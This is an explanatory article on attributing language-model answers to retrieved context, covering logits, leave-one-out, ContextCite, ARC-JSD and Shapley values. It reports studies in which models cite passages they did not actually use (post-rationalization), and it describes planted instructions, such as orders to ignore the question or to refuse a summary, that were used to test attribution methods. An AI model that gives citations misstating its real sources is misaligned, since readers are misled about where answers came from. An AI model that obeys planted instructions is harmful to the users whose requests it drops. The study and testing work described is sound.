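# Do a Language Model's Answer Logits Show Which Parts of the Context Caused the Answer?

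## Logits, causal influence and faithful explanation

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of a language model's input led it to write a particular statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) defined the task under this name in *ContextCite*. It comes up most often in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system fetches documents, software adds them to the model's prompt, and the model uses them to answer a question, usually with citations. Several methods for the task use logits, the raw scores a model gives to every piece of text it might write next.

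Suppose a reader asks what year a bridge opened. The search system supplies three documents, including a local history that gives the year as 1932, and the model answers "1932". The model may have taken the year from the local history or from a passage about something else. It may also have learned about the bridge in training, in which case it might have given the same year without any documents. A citation to the local history doesn't show where the year came from, because the model produces the citation the same way it produces the year, by predicting what text comes next.

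Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for this directly in *Cited but Unused*. They took a value that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, often a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model now gave the false value, it was following the passages. If it repeated the original, it was using in-weight knowledge, meaning what it learned in training and can state without the context. Across six open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could decide came from in-weight knowledge. The four models above 1.5 billion parameters still attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as to claims that did come from the passages. Two other studies used different tests and counted unfaithful citations rather than claims. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable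 Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions, and Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% were.

### From logits to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, and that number is the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With $\ell_y$ for the logit of token $y$ and $V$ for the vocabulary,

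$$p(y) = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{\ell_v}}.$$

Software then picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and runs the model again. An answer $R$ made of tokens $r_1, \ldots, r_n$, written from a context $C$ and a query $Q$, therefore has the probability

$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1}).$$

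Such products soon become tiny, so researchers usually work with their logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a single token the log-probability is

$$\log p(y) = \ell_y - \log \sum_{v \in V} e^{\ell_v}.$$

The log-odds of a token weigh it against everything else in the vocabulary taken together:

$$\log \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(y)} = \ell_y - \log \sum_{v \neq y} e^{\ell_v}.$$

The logit margin compares $y$ with one named rival $r$ and equals $\ell_y - \ell_r = \log\,(p(y)/p(r))$. Statisticians, however, use "logit" for the log-odds function. Cohen-Wang and colleagues follow this usage, so their "logit-scaled" probabilities are log-odds, not raw scores.

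Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because every exponential in the softmax is multiplied by $e^c$ and the factors cancel. Logits of 7 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 107 and 105, or of 2 and 0. So a logit of 7 has no meaning by itself, and neither does a change in one logit between two runs of the model. If removing a document lowered every logit by 2, including the answer's, the model would behave exactly as before.

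### One document, four measurements

Suppose, for simplicity, that each year is one token and that we can ignore every token except "1932" and "1937". With the local history in the prompt, "1932" has a logit of 7 and "1937" a logit of 5. Without it, their logits are 5 and 6.

| Measure for "1932" | With the document | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| Logit margin over "1937" | 2 | −1 | +3 |
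| Log-probability | −0.127 | −1.313 | +1.186 |
| Probability | 0.88 | 0.27 | +0.61 |

One intervention thus gives four measurements. The raw logit rises by 2, which doesn't include the drop of 1 in the logit for "1937". The margin includes both changes, so it rises by 3. The log-odds also rise by 3, because they equal the margin when there are only two tokens. The log-probability rises by only 1.19, because it cannot exceed zero and levels off as the token's probability approaches 1.

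That flattening can mislead. If another document raises the margin from 2 to 5, it adds 3, the same as the local history did, but it raises the log-probability by only 0.12 because the answer's probability was already high. Measured by log-probability, the local history is about ten times as important as the new document, but measured by margin, the two are equally important. Both rankings are valid, so a statement that one document "mattered more" is incomplete without the measure and the starting point.

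### Where a logit comes from

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at every token position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. An attention head at position $i$ computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights are never negative and sum to one. Each position also has a value vector $v_j$, computed from its own residual stream. The head forms the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. A position's contribution therefore depends on both its weight and its value vector. The other part of a layer, a feed-forward network, processes each position separately, so any effect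 the local history has on the year must pass through attention at some point.

After the last layer, and a rescaling step, the model multiplies the vector $h$ at the final position by an output matrix that has one row $W_y$ for each token. In the notation of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the logit is

$$\ell_y = h^\top W_y.$$

Madsen and colleagues define the attribution of an input token as the change in this raw logit when a trained stand-in for "nothing here" replaces the token. Under this definition, two models that give the same probabilities on every prompt can have different attributions. Adding any vector $u$ to every row of the output matrix shifts every logit by $h^\top u$. The softmax cancels the shift, so the probabilities stay the same. But replacing a token changes $h$, and therefore the size of the shift, so the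 attributions change. Measuring a margin, or subtracting the average of all the logits first, removes the problem.

### Causal influence

A source in the context has causal influence on an answer if changing the source changes the answer, or changes some stated measure of it such as the margin. A claim of causal influence therefore needs to specify both the change to the source and what was measured afterward. The standard notation for such a change is Judea Pearl's do-operator. $p(y \mid do(x = x'))$ is the distribution of outputs $y$ when an experimenter sets the prompt to $x'$, rather than observing prompts that happen to look like $x'$.

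Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Pearl's ladder of causal claims to sort research on the internal workings of language models. The bottom rung covers associations, the middle one the effects of interventions, and the top one counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in one particular case. Logit inspection belongs on the bottom rung. A high logit for "1932" with the local history in the prompt doesn't show what the logit would have been without it, and finding out requires running the model on a changed prompt. Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers and found that between 47% and 54%, depending on how conventional phrases are coded, could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. This figure is rough, because the annotators were language models that agreed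 with one another only moderately, and it concerns the wording of the claims rather than the soundness of the findings.

The usual intervention on a document in a prompt is to remove it. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) argues that only intervention can isolate genuine use of a document. By contrast, *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) holds that the logits of labels attached to the documents can capture the causal effect of context during ordinary generation.

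Removal is one of many ways to edit the context, and the choice of edit affects the result. Abbas and colleagues replaced values instead of removing them, and varied how far the false date was from the true one. On Qwen2.5-7B, they traced 4.6% of answers to in-weight knowledge when the dates were 2 to 5 years apart, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. I think that when a passage dates a modern bridge to the 1790s, the text itself gives grounds for rejecting the date, so the test partly measures resistance to an implausible edit.

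 Abbas and colleagues concede the point: a model might use a passage and still resist a change to it.

We can ask whether the local history affected the answer, through which internal route it acted, and whether the answer would have been different without it. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

The document's total effect shows whether it mattered. Removing the document and recomputing every layer lowers the margin of "1932" by 3, and that drop includes the document's influence through every route.

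Tracing the route of an influence through the network is harder. A direct effect is the influence along one immediate route, with everything else held at its original value. Suppose that a head in the last layer copies the year from the local history to the final position and so adds 1 to the margin. Suppose also that a head in an early layer picks out the local history as the relevant document, and that later layers turn this into the other 2. The early head may have no direct effect on the margin, but deleting its output would lower the margin by 2. Real networks seldom divide this cleanly, and the effects of separate routes need not add up to the total. Joshi and colleagues caution that if overwriting an internal signal changes the output, this shows that the signal is one way to change the answer, but other routes may have the same effect.

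Greedy decoding gives "1932" with the local history and "1937" without it, so the document changed the answer. Suppose instead that the logits without the document were 6 for "1932" and 5 for "1937". Removing the document would still lower the margin from 2 to 1 and the probability of "1932" from 0.88 to 0.73, but the model would still answer "1932", so the document would have causally influenced the score but not the greedy answer.

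Joshi and colleagues place questions about a specific run on the top rung of the causal ladder and consider most claims of this kind unverifiable, because they require an account of what stays fixed. This seems too pessimistic for the removal of a document. An experimenter can keep the weights, the rest of the prompt and the random seed fixed, then run the model again without the document to see what it would have written. The concern is stronger for internal variables, because it is often unclear what it would mean to change only one of them.

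### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An attribution is a kind of explanation, and an explanation can persuade people without being right about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output. A citation to a document that states the right year is plausible whether or not the model used the document. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation gives the model's real grounds. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

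Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor do better decisions by users show that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

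They also think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable. An explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a gap, and they ask for a graded notion in place of a yes-or-no one. Madsen and colleagues supply a way to put numbers on it. In their definition an attribution is faithful relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$: the change that it predicts, $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$, must lie close to the change that the intervention produces, $\Delta\ell_y$, so that

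$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi.$$

The intervention must also leave the model with the kind of input its training covered. Removing one of three documents should usually meet this condition, because prompts with two documents are not unusual, but overwriting the document's tokens with zeros may not. Under this definition, scores computed by removing documents agree perfectly with the removals that produced them, so they need to be tested on whether they predict other effects, such as that of removing two documents together.

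A citation can identify the sources that support a statement or the sources that caused the model to produce it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. The same sources would corroborate a sentence whichever model wrote it, but which sources contributed to it depends on the model. Worledge and colleagues define contribution for training data by comparing the model with one trained without the source. In an appendix, they extend the definition to the prompt by asking what the output would have been if the source had been absent.

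A passage can cause a statement without supporting it. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, a model that misreads a passage may write something that no source supports, and contributive attribution should then identify the misread passage. A passage can also support a statement it did not cause. For example, the local history supports "1932" even if the model wrote the year from knowledge stored in its weights and added the citation afterwards, a pattern that Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

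A check for support has no obvious way to detect that pattern. On Qwen2.5-7B, Abbas and colleagues used software to check whether the cited passage implied the claim, and tested whether the results could separate claims based on memory from claims based on the passages. The method scored 0.532, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They attribute the low score to a model that answers from memory citing a passage that agrees with it. That argument is sound for ordinary documents, but in their experiment they had deleted the original value from every passage, and none of the 35 memory-based claims cited a passage that contained it. A careful checker should have detected the mismatch, so the score was low partly because the software overlooked changed dates.

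Within contributive attribution, Worledge and colleagues separate a change in loss from a change in output. The loss here is the negative log-probability of the original answer. Removing the local history raises it by 1.19 when the remaining logits are 5 and 6, and by 0.19 when they are 6 and 5, but the greedy answer changes only in the first case. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the model would answer "3,475,000 meters" without a certain source, the loss on the original wording may well rise sharply, but the claim is the same, so the source does not count as a contributor to the output. If it would answer "at least 3,000 kilometers", the source does count. Existing work on training data had measured the change in loss, and they urged researchers to measure the change in output as well.

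## Removing part of the context and scoring the same answer again

The most direct way to measure a document's total effect is to delete the document and score the same answer again. Leave-one-out does this for each source in turn. The model first writes its answer $R$ from the full context $C$. Software then deletes one source $s_i$, leaves the query and the answer as they were, and runs the model over the whole text to read the probability it now gives each token of the old answer. The source's score is the fall in log-probability, which Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write as

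$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}).$$

A context of $|C|$ sources takes $|C|+1$ runs, one with everything in place and one for each deletion.

Keeping the answer fixed takes less computation, because scoring an existing answer takes one run of the model, while writing a new one takes a run for every token. It also makes the runs comparable, because they all score the same tokens. Two newly written answers could differ in length or wording, even if only because sampling picked a different token, and it would be unclear which scores to subtract from which.

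In the bridge example, the local history scores 1.19. A score near zero means the deletion hardly changed the answer's probability. A negative score means the answer became more probable without the source, as might happen with a document that gives the year as 1937.

In a longer answer, the changes at each token add up, and researchers treat the total in different ways. To attribute a single statement, Cohen-Wang and colleagues count only the tokens in that statement and leave the earlier part of the answer in place. *The Laws of Context Allocation* averages over the tokens, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Averaging and rescaling can both mislead. If the year is the only token that depends on the local history, the average is 0.24 in a five-token answer and 0.04 in a thirty-token answer, even though the document had the same effect in both. Rescaled scores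 sum to one even when no document had much effect, so a document can get a large share despite having little effect on the answer.

### Random deletions and a fitted model

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, ContextCite, deletes many sources at once. In each trial, it keeps each source with probability one half, drops the rest, and scores the original answer again. It records which sources it kept in a vector $v$, with a 1 for each source kept and a 0 for each source dropped. It also converts the answer's probability to log-odds, because a straight-line fit to probabilities could predict values below 0 or above 1. For all but the shortest answers, the log-odds are close to the log-probability. For example, an answer of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a log-probability of −4.46 and log-odds of −4.45.

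The next step is a regression that predicts the log-odds $y_j$ of trial $j$ from the vector $v_j$. ContextCite uses the lasso, which chooses an intercept $b$ and one weight per source to minimize

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - b - w^\top v_j\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i}|w_i|.$$

The second term penalizes weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. Whatever weight a source keeps is its score.

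The penalty makes sense if an answer depends on only a few sources, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was usually true. They counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two, and few sentences met this threshold even in long contexts. When few sources matter, the number of trials needed grows with the number of relevant sources but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

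Effects don't always add up like this. Suppose a question needs two documents, one that identifies the bridge and one that dates it, and the log-odds of the answer are 4 with both documents and 0 if either is missing. Leave-one-out gives each document a score of 4, so the scores sum to 8, although deleting both documents lowers the log-odds by only 4. Without the penalty, and with every combination equally common, the regression gives each document a weight of 2, the average of its effect when the other is present (4) and when it is absent (0). The fitted line then predicts 3 with both documents, 1 with either and −1 with neither, so each prediction is off by 1. Leave-one-out measures how much deleting a source from the full prompt changes the score, while a ContextCite weight approximates the source's average effect across prompts that lack about half of the other sources.

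Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores with two metrics. The top-$k$ log-probability drop deletes the $k$ highest-scoring sources together and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls. The linear datamodeling score uses a fresh set of random deletions. For each one, it adds up the scores of the sources that remain and takes the sum as a prediction. It then computes the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities $f(v_j)$:

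$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left(\{f(v_j)\},\ \{\textstyle\sum_i \tau_i v_{ji}\}\right).$$

A method that identifies the most important source but misjudges the rest can do well on the first metric and poorly on the second.

The ContextCite paper tested its method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat every baseline, including leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and attention weights, on both metrics. More deletions improved it further. On the top-1 drop it could at best equal leave-one-out, which measures that quantity directly. The number of runs ContextCite saves also depends on the length of the context. The news articles averaged 32 sentences, so leave-one-out would have needed about as many runs as ContextCite. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA averaged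 166 sentences, and there ContextCite needed about a fifth as many runs as leave-one-out.

ContextCite did less well in a later comparison. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) compared it with SHAP, which averages a source's contribution over the orders in which the sources could be added, and with a new method that uses the results so far to choose the next deletions. Each method was allowed 40 runs of Llama-3.1-8B. On multi-document questions from HotpotQA, deleting the top-ranked sentence lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.429 for ContextCite, 0.475 for SHAP and 0.521 for the new method. ContextCite came last on all three datasets, whether one, three or five sentences were deleted. Pan and colleagues suggest that the lasso needs more trials to pick out the right sentences.

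Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found the reverse for a version of SHAP, especially with few deletions, but the set-ups differed. Pan and colleagues fitted SHAP and their own method to the average log-probability per token while keeping ContextCite's original target, so some of the gap may come from the different targets rather than the choice of deletions.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Doubling the number of documents of the same length roughly quadruples the computation that leave-one-out needs, because there are twice as many runs and each is about twice as long. AttriBoT is a collection of shortcuts for reducing this computation, one of which leaves the scores unchanged. In a standard language model, the computation at each token depends only on the tokens before it, so when software deletes the seventh document, the model can reuse everything it computed for the first six. Over a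 full set of deletions, this saves about half of the work.

The other shortcuts are approximations. A hierarchical search first scores whole paragraphs by deleting them, keeps those with the largest scores, and then tests single sentences within that shortened context. This relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two on HotpotQA. Another shortcut gives the large model's answer to a smaller model from the same family and uses the smaller model's scores. The smaller model can also filter the sources before the large model scores the remaining ones again. When it discarded half of the sources, about 90% of the important ones remained.

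Together, the shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster, and the resulting scores were still closer to the large model's own leave-one-out scores than those from earlier methods. Liu and colleagues judged closeness by how well a method recovered the sources with unusually large scores. A small model's score may predict the large model's behavior well, but it measures how a deletion affects the small model rather than the model that wrote the answer.

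MIRAGE, a 2024 method, saves work differently. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it in two steps. The first compares the model's predictions with and without the context to find which tokens of the answer depend on it. In "The bridge opened in 1932", this might single out the year. The second traces those tokens back to parts of the context using gradients, which measure how fast a score would change under a very small change to the input. The first step removes the whole context, but the second removes nothing. As Madsen and colleagues point out, a gradient can predict the effect of a removal only if the model's response is nearly linear over the whole change, and ordinary training does not push the model toward this.

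### Comparing whole distributions

Li and colleagues' own method, ARC-JSD, deletes one sentence at a time and keeps the answer fixed, as leave-one-out does. But where leave-one-out reads only the probability of the token in the answer, ARC-JSD compares the model's entire distribution over the next token. Let $P_j$ be the distribution at token $j$ of the answer with the full context and $P_j^{(i)}$ the distribution without sentence $i$. The sentence's score is

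$$\sum_{j} \text{JSD}\left(P_j \,\|\, P_j^{(i)}\right).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) averages the two distributions, computes how far each is from that average, and then averages those two distances. It is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of one bit when they have no tokens in common.

The model gives "1932" and "1937" probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 with the local history in the context, and 0.27 and 0.73 without it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between these two distributions is 0.30 bits. If removing the document had instead raised the probability of "1932" from 0.27 to 0.88, the divergence would still be 0.30 bits, but the leave-one-out score would change from 1.19 to −1.19. So ARC-JSD doesn't distinguish a source that supported the answer from one that opposed it.

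The divergence also reflects changes that don't affect the answer's probability. Suppose "1932" has a probability of 0.6 with or without some document, but the remaining 0.4 goes to "1937" with the document and to "1941" without it. The leave-one-out score is zero and the divergence is 0.4 bits, more than for the local history. That is an error if the goal is to explain the probability of the year the model wrote, but not if the goal is to measure whether the document influenced the model at all.

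Li and colleagues checked how often each method's top-scoring sentence was the one the dataset marks as evidence, using three question-answering datasets and four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. ARC-JSD picked the marked sentence more often than ContextCite, MIRAGE and a method based on logits, by about 10.7% on average, and ran up to three times faster. It still needs a model run for every sentence in the context, so ContextCite with 32 deletions takes less compute on long contexts.

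Li and colleagues also suggest reporting that the model used no passage when no sentence reaches 0.02 bits, instead of naming the highest-scoring candidate. This avoids the problem with rescaled shares, but a fixed cutoff is easier to reach in a long answer because the score sums over tokens.

### Containing the answer and being used

A sentence that a dataset marks as evidence supports the answer. Checking scores against that sentence tests corroborative attribution, and it provides evidence about causes only if the model relied on the sentence. An August 2026 experiment on generative search in *The Laws of Context Allocation* depends on the same assumption.

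The experiment used sets of documents in which exactly two contained a correct answer, a different one in each, and the rest were padding. It tested how well different scores separated these two from the padding, measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen answer-bearing document scores higher than a randomly chosen padding document. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In sets of 24 documents with padding from unrelated questions, two standard measures of similarity between the query and a document came close to 1: BM25, which counts shared words, and cosine similarity between text embeddings. Leave-one-out reached only 0.829.

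The result reversed when the padding was passages that had been retrieved for the same question but did not contain the answer. With three documents, BM25 scored 0.444 and cosine similarity 0.484. Leave-one-out scored 0.876 with three documents and 0.824 with 24, almost the same as with unrelated padding. The similarity measures had been detecting the topic, which ruled out unrelated passages but didn't help when every passage was on topic.

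The experiment shows that similarity to the query is a poor guide to which document contains the answer. It is less clear whether the experiment also validates leave-one-out as a measure of which documents the model used, because a document counted as containing the answer only if an accepted form of the answer appeared in it word for word. For the bridge question, a page that mentions a flood in 1932 would count, but a page that says the bridge opened two years after the 1930 flood would not, although a model could easily work out the year from it.

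Even with perfect labels, an AUC of 0.82 would be hard to interpret. Leave-one-out may have missed documents that the model used. But the model may also have been able to produce an answer without the document, or may have given only one of the two answers. In either case, a low score for a document containing the answer would be correct. A passage without the answer can also affect the wording of the response, and according to the study, such padding may legitimately shape the text when the model writes freely.

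Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) compare leave-one-out with string matching in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They had Llama-3.1-8B write short biographies from lists of facts, then attributed each sentence using both methods. The top leave-one-out choice was among the top string matches in only 12.8% of cases, while the reverse comparison gave 100%. Such a large asymmetry suggests that the figures depend heavily on how the measure handles ties, so they are weak evidence that the methods disagree.

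A better test would use a source known to have caused the output. Planted instructions come close, since an experimenter can insert an instruction, such as an order to ignore the question, and see whether the model obeys. In a test by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the attack worked on Llama-3-8B in 91 of 100 cases, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of them. On Phi-3-mini, it ranked the planted text first in 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of attacks optimized by an algorithm, though each set had only about twenty examples.

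ContextCite appeared to miss one planted instruction, which was meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York. Instead, it gave the highest score to a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire. But the model refused even without the planted text, so the score was probably right, and the planted text was probably mislabeled as the cause. Planted instructions are also unusually strong influences, so success with them doesn't show that a method would detect a document with just enough influence to change the answer from one year to another.

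### What a removal score establishes

A leave-one-out score measures the causal effect of deleting a particular text on the probability of a particular string. The string includes the wording as well as the fact, so if the local history says that the bridge "opened to traffic" in 1932 and the model repeats the phrase, deleting the document may lower the probability of the phrase even if the year remains just as likely. The score also applies only to one model and one prompt, so the local history could have a different score if the documents around it changed.

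The main objection to deleting text is that it can damage what is left as well as remove information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. If the answer then becomes less probable, the cause may be the changed meaning of the third sentence rather than the loss of the second. Madsen and colleagues argue more generally that when an edit produces an input unlike anything in training, the model's response reflects how it handles strange text, not how the deleted text affected the original answer.

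Some of this damage doesn't change how sources rank. If every deletion lowered the log-probability by an extra 0.5, every leave-one-out score would be 0.5 too high and the order would stay the same. A drop proportional to the number of deleted sentences would add the same amount to every ContextCite weight, before the penalty. In both cases the scores would be too high, and a source with no influence would appear to have some. Damage that varies by source, as in the pronoun example, can also change the order.

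The size of the deleted piece probably matters too. ContextCite typically gives the model an article with half of its sentences missing, which is stranger than a prompt with one document fewer, and text with missing words is stranger still. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted single words instead of whole sentences, ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of new deletions less well. They suggest this is because words depend on one another more than sentences do, or because an answer draws on many words at once.

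In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, deleting a whole document was not enough by itself to produce a high score. The paper set a threshold that 5% of unrelated documents exceeded, then applied it to passages that were on the right topic but contained no answer. When the scored text stayed the same for every context size, the share of these passages above the threshold was close to 5%. When the model wrote a new answer for each size, this apparent error rate rose as high as 37%, which the paper attributes to longer and more hedged answers in wide contexts.

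### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues address this objection in their definition of faithfulness, which requires validity as well as agreement between predicted and observed effects. Validity means that the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way, or was explicitly prepared for them during training. They argue that common methods fail this requirement because they substitute zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks that the model never learned to handle.

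The linear datamodeling score tests whether predicted effects agree with measured ones, or at least come in the right order. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend that users hold back a few deletions from their own data and run this test on them. But the held-back prompts are as badly damaged as those used to fit the scores. A high score therefore doesn't establish validity, because a method could predict the model's reactions to damaged text very well and still reveal little about how the model used the intact text.

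To meet the validity condition, Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model trained to restore tokens hidden behind a special mask token. A prompt with some parts masked is therefore the kind of input it was trained on. They report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so this training doesn't seem to severely harm performance. Existing models would need further training on masked text to benefit, and Madsen and colleagues expect that to give weaker guarantees.

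Masking is also valid only to a degree, even for a model trained on masked text. Standard training masks each token independently, so it almost never hides one whole document while leaving the text around it intact. Document attribution needs exactly that kind of masking. The model may generalize from scattered masks to a solid block of them, but this has to be tested. Masking also leaves evidence that text was there and roughly how long it was, and the model has learned to guess the missing text. For example, if the local history reads "the bridge opened in" and a mask hides the year, the remaining words still show that the document gave a date.

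Rezaee and colleagues face the same difficulty with models they can reach only through a commercial interface. They train a smaller model to imitate the target model and periodically update it with the target's answers to masked prompts. This prepares the smaller model for altered inputs, but the target still receives prompts that its training may not have covered.

### Deletion, placeholders and replacement text

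With an ordinary model, any edit the experimenter chooses has side effects. Deletion shortens the prompt, moves later text forward and joins passages that were apart. If the documents are numbered and software renumbers them after each deletion, an answer that cites document 3 may lose probability only because a different document now has that number. *The Laws of Context Allocation* therefore kept every label fixed. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' set-up for HotpotQA, by contrast, deleting a document's last remaining sentence also removed its title.

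Replacing a document with a placeholder such as "[document removed]" avoids the shift in position, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention this as an alternative to deletion. But for a model that hasn't been trained to handle placeholders, the placeholder may be a more unusual input than a missing document, or may lead to a more cautious answer because it indicates that information is missing.

Replacing the source with neutral text of the same length keeps the positions and looks more natural, but it adds content. The score then measures the difference between the source and its substitute. The most extreme substitute contradicts the source, as in Abbas and colleagues' test with false dates. A document that gives 1937 would both remove the support for "1932" and add support for "1937", so the margin would probably fall by more than 3, the drop from deletion.

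*The Laws of Context Allocation* compared deleting text with replacing it with neutral text. One test, on sets with repeated evidence, measured how many of the known answers appeared in the top-ranked documents. Deletion improved on a random ranking by 14.4 percentage points, neutral text by 13.4 and ContextCite by 10.5. Scores also shrank at nearly the same rate under both edits as the context grew. Shifts in position therefore seem to contribute little to the scores of whole documents. Both results are averages, though, so the two edits may still give a particular document different scores. Replacing the sentence about Charlie with a neutral remark about the weather also wouldn't solve the problem caused by deleting it, because "he" would still refer to John.

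## Repeated evidence and facts the model already knows

Even if deleting a document did no damage to the rest of the prompt, its leave-one-out score could still mislead. The score is zero whenever the model can get the same fact from another document or from its training, even if the model used the deleted document.

### Two documents that give the same year

Suppose documents A and B both give 1932 as the year the bridge opened. The margin of "1932" over "1937" is 2 when the prompt contains either document or both, and −1 when it contains neither. Deleting only A leaves the margin at 2, so A's leave-one-out score, measured here as the drop in the margin, is 2 − 2 = 0. B's score is 0 for the same reason. Deleting both lowers the margin by 2 − (−1) = 3.

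Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. With $N$ the set of all $n$ sources and $f(S)$ the margin when the prompt contains only the sources in $S$, the value of source $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

This is the average of what a source adds across every order in which the sources could enter the prompt. If A enters first, it raises the margin from −1 to 2, adding 3. If B enters first, A adds nothing. A's value is therefore (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, and B's is the same.

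An unpenalized linear fit over the four possible prompts gives the same numbers. A's weight is the average margin with A minus the average margin without it, which is (2 + 2)/2 − (2 − 1)/2 = 1.5. But the fit is poor, with every prediction off by 0.75. Its intercept is −0.25, so it predicts a margin of −0.25 with neither document, 1.25 with one and 2.75 with both.

| Measure | A | B | Question it answers |
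|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | How far does the margin fall if only this document is missing? |
| Joint removal | 3 for the pair | 3 for the pair | How far does it fall if the fact is missing from the prompt? |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | What is this document's share of the total effect? |
| Linear weight | 1.5 | 1.5 | How much does this document add on average across the four prompts? |

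The last two measures agree only because there are two documents. With $k$ copies, each has a Shapley value of $3/k$ but a linear weight of $3/2^{k-1}$, because a copy changes the margin only when all the others are missing. For ten copies, these are 0.3 and about 0.006. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that ContextCite's linear model might fail when many sources repeat the same information, and these figures support that. Random deletion removes all ten copies in only one of 1,024 trials on average, so in about 97% of 32-trial runs the margin would never change and ContextCite would give every copy a zero. The same kind of regression can estimate Shapley values, as they explain, but it has to give extra weight to prompts that contain very few or nearly all of the sources.

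Shapley values make most sense when there is something to divide, such as payment. *MaxShapley* (2025) proposes them for sharing credit among the publishers whose pages a search system uses. It scores how well each page supports each key point of the answer, then computes the shares from those scores without deleting anything, so the shares are closer to corroborative attribution than to a measurement of what changed the model's output. Equal shares also let a publisher gain credit by repeating a document. If B's publisher adds another copy, each of the three documents gets 1, and that publisher's total rises from 1.5 to 2 although the answer is the same.

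### How often evidence repeats

In real documents, facts often appear more than once. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for copies of the facts needed to answer questions about long PDFs, such as a sentence that restates a value from a chart. They found a copy outside the benchmark's marked evidence for 19.5% of 154 test questions from MMLongBench-Doc. In MMDocRAG, where a search system had already picked candidate passages, an unmarked passage alone supplied a required fact for 28.1% of 196 questions. A language model did the labeling, and a check by two human reviewers suggested that it had missed some copies and that the true rate is about a third in both benchmarks.

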